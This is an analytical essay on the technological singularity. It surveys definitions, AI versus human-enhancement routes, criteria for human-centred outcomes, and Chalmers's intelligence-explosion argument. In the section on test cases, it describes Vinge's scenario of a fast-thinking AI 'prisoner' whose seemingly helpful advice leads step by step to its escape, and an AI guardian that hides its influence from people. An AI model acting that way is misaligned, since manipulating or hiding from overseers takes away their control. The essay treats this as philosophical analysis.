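# Can a technological singularity be steered toward human-centred outcomes? The AI route and its alternatives

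## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating change and greater-than-human intelligence transform the world so thoroughly that human affairs no longer continue as we know them. In most accounts, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that builds better AI. In others, people enhance their own abilities with implants, altered genes or direct links to computers. Both routes lead to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The term has had several meanings since the 1950s, so people who disagree about whether a singularity will happen are often talking about different events.

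### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician who did early work on electronic computing and died in 1957. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam describes this in one sentence, without giving a cause or date or mentioning thinking machines, although von Neumann worked on a theory of automata towards the end of his life. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers tend to quote it as von Neumann's own words.

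The statistician I. J. Good described a possible cause of a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later writers quote the passage but omit that proviso. Even with the proviso, Good favoured building such a machine, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

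Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name in a 1983 magazine article. Its best-known statement is his paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that animals can often adapt to new problems only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by working through "what if" questions in their heads. A superhuman mind would run such simulations faster still, and could use them to design an even more intelligent mind. Vinge thought people would then have to discard their existing models of the world, and that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate seriously were already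 running into "an opaque wall across the future". He took the idea of a runaway process from Good but did not share Good's hope of controlling it, because he thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider readership with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which very rapid technological change irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning fundamental change in technical approach, doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s. Growth would remain finite, with no mathematical rupture, but history would seem to break to people who had not enhanced themselves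 with technology. Kurzweil expects many people to enhance themselves, because he sees the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains.

### Senses and schools

By 2005, the word "singularity" covered an unexplained break in history, runaway machine design, a limit to foresight and a very steep curve. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes a loose, a moderate and a strict sense.

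In the loose sense, which fits von Neumann's remark, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which Chalmers regards as the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. The strict sense is a point at which both become infinite. To reach it, Chalmers adds a "speed explosion" to the intelligence explosion. If machines design faster processors and then run on them, each round of design takes less time than the last, and on idealised assumptions infinitely many rounds fit into a few years. Chalmers grants that known physics does not allow this to continue forever, but machines might still reach the limits of what is physically possible, and human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

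Showing that nothing in nature grows to infinity therefore refutes only the strict sense, which hardly anyone defends as a forecast. Writers have since divided the moderate sense further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, distinguishes an explosion that needs only better AI software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI-driven improvement in chip production as well.

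In an earlier piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, divided the field into three schools based on their arguments. Each school has a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart |
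| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

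The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims mostly conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. The forecast contradicts both the event-horizon school, which holds that nobody can predict anything about that period, and the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to outpace Moore's law once minds faster than human ones are doing the research.

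The schools overlap more in practice than they appear to in the table. Vinge, who argued that events after the singularity are unpredictable, based his date for it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This is consistent, because he extrapolated only up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but it means that the event-horizon school's dates come from the accelerating-change school's reasoning. The strong event-horizon claim also looks overstated, since a weak chess player who cannot foresee a champion's moves can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

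### A definition with three parts

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century have three things in common: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The accounts disagree about the cause and the timescale, about whether the singularity is an event or a period, and about whether the superintelligence would be machine or human.

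Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. Depending on the author, that quantity is intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output, or the frequency of milestones in biological and technical history. Eden uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score no longer measures anything useful about them.

Discontinuity is the least precise of the three. Eden takes the idea from the physics of black holes, not from mathematical infinity. Just as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, people before a singularity supposedly cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence. Eden allows this break to last a few hours or several decades. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) likewise contrasts a "hard takeoff", over in a very short time, with a "soft takeoff" that takes years and whose beginning and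 end people might dispute. People living through a break that lasts decades would find it hard to tell from fast growth. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and that it belonged to one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. Eden's definition is broad enough to include that description, which is a reason to use the definition carefully.

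The Industrial Revolution meets every part of Eden's definition except superintelligence, since it brought both acceleration and a break with the past. According to Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2*, the economist Robin Hanson has estimated that it multiplied the growth rate of humanity's total output by about 60, and that farming had earlier multiplied it by about 250. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson observes that each transition took much less time than the previous economy had needed to double in size, and he calls both transitions singularities. Eden's definition excludes both because ordinary human minds did all the inventing. Eden mentions in a footnote that an earlier version of the definition left out superintelligence, on the ground that everyone took it as implied. Taken literally, that version would have included the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's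 usage has the advantage that economic growth can be measured, while superintelligence so far cannot, but he is answering a different question.

By contrast, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argues in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012) that the coming singularity is "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, such as the emergence of life. He measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. This is about 2 ergs for the Sun, roughly 20,000 for a human body, 150,000 for a human brain, 500,000 for humanity as a whole and around 30 million for a modern jet aircraft. Plotted over nearly 14 billion years, the values rise exponentially, and Chaisson expects new forms of complexity to supplant humanity as the most complex system known.

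This counterargument is weaker than Eden suggests. Eden calls it powerful and reads it as accepting acceleration and superintelligence while rejecting discontinuity. But Chaisson writes far more about complexity than about intelligence, and a jet engine scores higher than a brain on the energy measure without being any kind of mind. Chaisson also calls every major evolutionary milestone a "singularity" and denies only that the next one is special. That leaves open whether it would be a discontinuity, since an event that is routine on a cosmic scale can still end human affairs as people know them.

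The remaining case is a world full of very capable tools but no superhuman mind. In Vinge's account, hardware might become extremely powerful and then level off because engineers could not automate the complex work of designing the next generation. Commercial devices would be impressive, but nothing would "wake up", and people might remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Vinge did not consider this a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Eden's definition also excludes this case.

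The verdict, however, depends on what counts as a mind. Vinge writes of computers that are "awake". Chalmers sets consciousness aside for his argument and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. By that standard, a set of tools that outdid the best humans in nearly every field, including research, would be a superintelligence. The tools-only world differs from one with a superintelligence only if the tools remain narrow or still need people to do the hardest part of improving them.

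### Four routes, two kinds of scenario

Nothing in Eden's three parts says how superintelligence arises. Vinge listed four ways, and took their number as a further reason for confidence that one would succeed:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent;
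- biological methods of improving the natural human intellect.

The biological route is the only one that does not depend heavily on better computer hardware. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA. The term covers, to some degree, any improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on, so a person with a doctorate and a good workstation was already an example in 1993. By the 2005 talk, Vinge also listed bioscience under IA. The term now usually has the wider meaning of using technology to raise human abilities, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind.

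Eden uses this contrast to sort all singularity scenarios into two kinds. In the AI scenario, the superintelligence is software, separate from any human mind. In the IA scenario, it is posthuman, meaning our descendants or ourselves after biology merges with technology. Writers usually present the AI scenario as a possible catastrophe and the IA scenario as liberation from disease, ageing and want. The word "singularity" is therefore used for both what may be the worst event in human history and what may be the best. Eden blames this for much of the confusion in the press, including an article that mixed up the two scenarios while trying to debunk myths about AI.

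Conflating the two scenarios affects more than tone, because evidence against one often has no bearing on the other. Vinge acknowledged that a fast new channel into the brain would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. That is a serious obstacle to intimate interfaces, but it is not evidence about whether software can write better software. Similarly, a warning about an indifferent machine does not apply, without changes, to a person with an implant. A critic who conflates the two can end up refuting a position that nobody holds, and an enthusiast can answer fears about machines with promises about medicine.

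Eden's pairing of AI with disaster and IA with transcendence is too simple, however. Vinge had hoped to find IA clearly safer but remained unsure. Some cases also fit both categories. Brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer) appears among the posthuman scenarios in the Eden Study summary of the essay volume, while Chalmers uses it as a reason to expect artificial intelligence. A network that becomes a single intelligent entity together with its users would consist of both software and people. Kurzweil expects computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and humans to merge with the technology afterwards, so his forecast begins as an AI scenario and ends as an IA one.

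## What would count as a human-centred outcome

An outcome can be human-centred in who the superintelligent beings are, how well they live, or who is in charge, and it can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two. In the IA scenario, as Eden describes it, our descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. That description addresses the first two criteria but leaves open who would be in charge. Knowing whether a superintelligence is a machine or an augmented person is therefore not enough to decide whether people should welcome it.

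### Control, succession and welfare

Under the control reading, an outcome is human-centred if humans keep making the decisions that shape their future. Under the succession reading, it is human-centred if the superintelligent beings are humans or develop from humans. Under the welfare reading, it is human-centred if people fare well, whether or not they have altered themselves and no matter who is in charge.

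An outcome could include human control, human wellbeing or successors who began as humans without including the other two. A government could use obedient machines to impoverish most of its citizens. Posthumans who began as people could take over and exploit everyone who had stayed human. A machine could look after people well but make all their decisions. Globaia's online chart *How It Could Go* places 26 possible futures on two axes, one for how much control humans keep and one for how much wellbeing results. Humans give up control in most of them, but that reflects which scenarios were chosen and doesn't show how likely they are. Neither axis records whether the beings that take over began as humans.

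All three readings judge the future from humanity's side. Chalmers calls this subjective value and distinguishes it from objective value, which is how good it is from a neutral standpoint that a world exists. If nonhuman systems replaced all humans, that would plausibly be bad for us, but someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could still call it an improvement. In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2021) discusses Ted Chu, who holds a similar view. Chu thinks human happiness is worth pursuing only so far as it serves the evolution of the cosmos, and hopes that humans will create "cosmic beings" to carry that evolution further. Blackford finds no convincing argument in Chu that anyone is obliged to adopt a goal that serves none of their own values. People may still find Chu's goal inspiring, but they do not have to give up a human standard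 for it.

### Four test cases

| Case | Do humans decide? | Did the superintelligent beings begin as humans? | Do people fare well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent machine guardian | No | No | Yes |
| A small enhanced elite ruling everyone else | Only the elite | Yes | The elite do; the rest depend on them |
| A population of uploaded minds | Yes, if uploads count as human | Yes, if an upload continues a human life | Only if uploads are conscious and their lives go well |
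| Humans formally in charge of systems they cannot understand | In name | No | It depends on what the systems do |

The machine guardian appears as the "Benevolent Dictator" in a list of scenarios from the Future of Life Institute. In this scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is a good thing. Meckien (2024), in *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, introduces a talk in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that superintelligent AI would be disastrous even if its makers succeeded in making it friendly. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's "neo-republican" philosophy, in which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so are people ruled by a friendly AI. Someone who thinks of freedom as the absence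 of actual interference could accept the guardian if its rules were light, but people who had handed over control would still have no remedy if its values turned out to be slightly wrong.

An enhanced elite would fully satisfy the succession reading, and humans of a sort would be making the decisions. But humans also make the decisions in every tyranny, so the control reading has to specify which humans. Vinge reports that one of his informal reviewers saw amplifying individuals as a way of creating "a rather sinister elite". Such an elite could form without anyone planning it. Bronstein (2010), reviewing *Humanity's End* by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, points out that the world's poor, who cannot avoid even easily remedied diseases such as malaria, would never get to choose between enhancing themselves and staying as they are, because they would have no access to the technology.

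Uploaded minds are harder to classify because the relevant facts are disputed. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a computer system organised exactly like a conscious brain would also be conscious. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce (2012) holds that digital computers are, as far as anyone can tell, "zombies" that process information without experiencing anything. If he is right about uploads, nobody in an apparently contented society of them would fare well or badly. A further question is whether an upload is the same person as its original, which matters more to the succession reading than to the welfare reading.

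In the remaining case, humans approve every decision but cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than their masters. He argues that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The masters would have approved each step. People might not notice such a loss of control. In the Future of Life Institute's "Protector God" scenario, for example, the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of directing their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

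People can rely on something they do not understand without losing control of it. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still refuse a drug, consult another doctor and find out whether other patients recovered. Humans would stay in control of systems beyond their understanding only as long as they could check the results independently and reject them without being overridden.

### Chalmers's four options

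Chalmers asks what place humans could have in a world that contains systems more intelligent than they are. He sees four options:

- extinction;
- isolation, in which humans have little or no contact with the superior systems, perhaps because one side or both live in a virtual world;
- inferiority, in which the two share a world and interact, but humans are the lesser party;
- integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

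Extinction is obviously against our interests. Chalmers thinks many people would see isolation as a retreat that blinds them to progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable, because artificial systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it threatens to make human lives much less significant. He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the systems valued our happiness above everything else, which is the benevolent guardian case, but he would much rather be their peer, which leaves integration as the remaining option.

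People could achieve integration by enhancing their brains, or by uploading themselves and then enhancing the uploads, either before machines overtook them or afterwards with the machines' help. But Chalmers expects that people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run. He considers it safest to replace the brain gradually, part by part.

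He argues here from self-interest, and the argument is most convincing to someone who can count on being among the integrated. He treats humanity as a single "we" with one fate. If some people integrate while others refuse or cannot afford to, the others end up in a position of inferiority to former humans.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed protecting the weaker party by familiar means, such as legal contracts under which an older generation pays a younger one to preserve certain loyalties. In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers doubts that humans would have enough to offer much more powerful systems, or that such systems would have much incentive to respect human law. Even similar values might not protect humans, as the history of invading and indigenous societies shows. Chalmers is writing about AI, but the same doubt applies to an enhanced elite, since sharing human ancestry with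 the invaders did not protect indigenous societies.

### Becoming one's own successor

Vinge's best case, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is also a form of integration. If people could tailor the singularity to their most extravagant hopes, he writes, humans would become their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Lives might last as long as the universe allowed. The successors would treat unaltered people benignly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". By the three readings, this is succession with welfare, because the successors have control and unaltered people have at most the appearance of it.

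Vinge was not sure that people would want even this. He argued that a mind that stayed at the same capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow. Once it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" The later being would still be everything the original was, but so much more that the original might hardly matter to it.

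This doubt undermines another part of the best case, in which Vinge relies on the successors' memory of their origins to make them treat others decently. If a mind can lose sympathy with its own earlier self, it is hard to see why it would keep any for anyone else. Vinge recalls a rule he attributes to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He finds the idea wonderful but admits that most of his friends do not believe it, since it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

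Another difficulty with the welfare reading is that it depends on how well each person fares, which we can assess only if persons stay separate. But Vinge expects superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink a self to suit the problem at hand. He suspects that our ideas of good and evil also depend on persons staying separate.

Pearce asks whether humanity's successors will also be our descendants. People might rewrite their own genes, build AI into their bodies and gradually become superintelligent, or a nonbiological superintelligence might take over. He thinks this contrast may be too simple, because enhanced biology will become increasingly synthetic. He expects humans to live in symbiosis with AI and then undergo a metamorphosis, after which humans of the present kind would no longer exist. He compares this to growing up, in which small children cease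 to exist without anyone dying. He does not regard it as a loss, because he considers unaltered human nature, with its readiness for violence, a greater threat to the future than runaway AI.

The comparison with growing up suits an individual who changes slowly and willingly, but it fits a population less well because children normally all grow up, while some humans would presumably stay as they are. Those humans would be like children living among adults who were no longer their parents.

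### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar thinks that people should not radically enhance themselves. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of *Humanity's End*, defines radical enhancement as raising people's attributes and abilities far above what humans can attain today. His benchmarks, according to Blackford, are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment (1875–1997). Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range.

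His objection starts from what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement could serve some human values, such as long life, at the expense of others, such as attachment to the people one now loves. It would also change the standards people use to judge the result, so someone might make a choice that was bad by every standard they held at the time and be glad of it afterwards. Even if posthumans were content, that would not show that humans had been right to become posthuman. Chalmers similarly warns that a superintelligence might fulfil our values by changing them.

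In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar adds that radical enhancement is imprudent for the vast majority of people because it threatens their identities. He allows exceptions, just as it makes sense to risk death by jumping from an out-of-control car if it is speeding towards a cliff. This is a large concession when discussing a singularity, because an advocate of integration can argue that people face a similar danger in a world about to contain superintelligent machines.

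Agar is also concerned about those who stay human. According to Bronstein, Agar sees no evidence that posthumans would share our values, relationships or culture. The gap in ability might resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees, which would rule out moral reciprocity. People with centuries of life at stake would even have a motive to carry out medical experiments on people with shorter lives. *Humanity's End* concludes that it is permissible for humans to prevent such beings from coming into existence.

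A paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, argues that only morally impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent such people from existing, and that morally enhanced people are unlikely to inflict it. The argument doesn't cover people who have enhanced only their intelligence. It also doesn't address the possibility that unenhanced people could fare badly without anyone wronging them.

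Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for species relativism to give the objection much support. He notes that the values they do share need not include remaining human, and may well include a wish to escape human limits. He adds that people often make choices that will change their values, such as becoming parents or training as doctors, and that they manage because they are already somewhat open to change.

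Still, Blackford concedes that a new parent can learn from other parents, while nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. He also worries that humans and posthumans might lose the spontaneous empathy that now makes cooperation possible. He therefore wants people to approach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing repeatedly to take stock. This answers much of Agar's objection, but only if change is slow enough to allow the pauses.

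Each of the three readings needs a specific test when applied to a particular route. Control depends on which people could still refuse what the superintelligent beings propose. Succession depends on whether those beings began as people and still care about what they were. Welfare depends on how altered and unaltered people would each fare, judged by values people hold before the change. An AI-driven singularity fails the succession test because its superintelligent beings would not have begun as people, so it could be human-centred only in terms of control or welfare.

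## The argument that AI would improve itself to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt Good's case for an intelligence explosion as an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, or "AI++", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

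1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon.

Chalmers qualifies each premise, and the conclusion that superintelligence will exist, with "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still doubt that anyone now alive will see a superintelligence. Others had made bolder predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

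### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back; disinclination, where people or machines could build a successor but do not want to; and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

The definition is deliberately narrow. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would amount to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. If machines more intelligent than people turned out to be no better at designing machines, that would not count as a defeater. The capacity would be missing, and the argument would be wrong. The distinction is less clear for resources. A shortage of energy might keep machines from using a capacity they have, or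 it might mean that they never had it. Chalmers admits that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

He considers motives the most likely defeaters. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realised a successor would not be in their interests. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating greater ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might hold it back if it came later.

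The novelist Charles Stross thinks disinclination will take effect much earlier. According to Hanson's summary in *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Stross considers human-equivalent AI unlikely because people want machines that perform human-like tasks, but not machines that are lazy, moody or driven by their own motives. Hanson answers that we can infer little about when AI will appear or how fast it will improve from the ways it would differ from people. His answer also supports Chalmers's argument, because a system can count as human-level AI without having a human temperament.

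### Can a machine match the human mind?

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is based on brain emulation. The brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. An emulation that behaved like an intelligent human would be human-level AI.

Philosophers have attacked each step. In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas held that a human can see that the statement is true, and so can do something the corresponding machine cannot. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought. John Searle accepted that a computer might reproduce a person's behaviour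 but denied that this would give it a mind.

Chalmers thinks all these objections fail, but his argument does not depend on refuting them. Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus holds that it does not work by following symbolic rules. Both positions are compatible with the brain being a physical mechanism, and engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes, whether or not it counts as a computer. Searle's objection does not affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

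That leaves the possibility that something nonphysical, which nobody can reproduce, affects how the brain behaves. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

Other critics think emulating a brain would omit too much. In *Introduction*, a guide to the first responses to Chalmers, Awret (2012) reports that the AI researcher Francis Heylighen regards the brain as inseparable from its surroundings, and that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considers consciousness crucial to understanding and wisdom. In his reply, Chalmers suggests giving the system a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulating the environment along with the brain. He allows roughly a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for its body and surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants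 estimates", and his argument is much easier to defend with a deadline centuries away.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in this reasoning. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks the question necessarily lives on one of them, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. The separate evolution of considerable intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because observers could have existed without it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet. Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument only a supporting role.

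### How close AI is in late 2026

Developers built today's leading systems using machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data, rather than brain emulation or artificial evolution. Chalmers had listed machine learning as another possible route.

The most striking results are in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos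 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step.

These results bear on the argument of Lucas and Penrose, who took mathematical insight as their main example of what machines lack. Gödel's theorem still applies to any consistent formal system, so the results do not settle whether it limits machines in a way that it does not limit humans. But if such a limit exists, it has not stopped machines from solving problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

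AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work, but from a much lower starting point. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on real freelance projects. The index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000 (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as highly.

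In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, nearly double the next-best model's 8.3%. Part of that gain may have come from better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this gain alone enough to show that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible for AI. He also quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that is much stronger at some things than others.

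The research group Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models averaged 65% on Epoch's scoring scheme. They argue that most benchmarks overstate what AI can do in a real job, partly because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

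Whether human-level AI already exists depends on how one weighs these uneven results. Chalmers's threshold is the average human, while the Remote Labor Index compares AI with a professional in each trade. An average person would presumably fail most of the 240 projects, so 41.3% may be well above that person's score. But most people can learn a job and then do all of it acceptably, which the Epoch tests suggest current models cannot yet do reliably.

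In 2010 Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He saw software as the main obstacle and believed nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. Just over half of those three decades have passed, and AI now exceeds nearly everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work. His estimate now looks too cautious, and the first premise looks considerably more secure than his argument required.

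### Extending AI beyond the human level

The second premise depends on whether people create human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a method of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If they do, then by definition they will soon be able to build AI that is more intelligent than humans.

Reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not clearly extendible. Parents cannot have more intelligent children just by getting better at conceiving them, although genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar limitation. A more accurate emulation behaves more like the original brain, so once it is accurate enough, further accuracy adds no intelligence. Emulations could still lead indirectly to an extendible method, by running on faster hardware, working in large groups or helping researchers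 understand how thinking works.

Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers can usually improve them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers that the second premise requires only a small extension, from human-level AI to AI+, and that later systems may invent different methods. The premise would fail only if, by a remarkable coincidence, human intelligence were at or near a maximum, or people's ability to create intelligence ran out exactly at their own level.

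The record since 2025 suggests that machine learning has been extendible so far. The automation rate more than doubled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one company's model. But the index cannot show whether this will continue past the human level, because it counts work far better than a professional's the same as work that only matches a professional's. The mathematical results are better evidence on that point, but they cover only one field, while AI+ would be more intelligent overall than the most intelligent human.

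### The step to superintelligence

To support the last premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its designer, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Because AI₁ is more intelligent by δ, it should be able to design a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could have designed. The same reasoning leads to AI₃, and so on. If no defeater intervenes and each step is at least δ, enough steps will produce superintelligence. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

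The argument relies on what David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence requires 100 times the starting level, the process takes 49 generations, since 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107. The thesis has to hold only over that range and only for one suitable type of system, so physical limits far above that range do not affect the argument.

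Now suppose, as Chalmers does in considering how the thesis might fail, that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The percentages add up to 20:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

Because each gain builds on the previous ones, the total is slightly higher, at about 21%. The first three generations achieve most of this, and no number of further generations could exceed it. Every machine would design a more intelligent successor, as Good said, but none would come close to superintelligence.

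Gains can also shrink slowly enough that intelligence has no upper limit, yet still be too small to matter in practice. Suppose the first generation of machines improved on its predecessor by 10%, the second by a half of 10%, the third by a third of 10%, and so on. Intelligence would eventually pass any level, but multiplying it by 100 would take tens of billions of billions of generations. The argument therefore depends on how large the improvements are, as well as on whether machines can keep improving their successors.

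McDermott argued that Chalmers's logic is flawed because the gains in intelligence could shrink with each step. Chalmers points out that the induction defines each step as a gain of at least δ, so gains cannot shrink below that size. This defends the logic but leaves open whether real machines would achieve steps that large. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander expects increases in intelligence to bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

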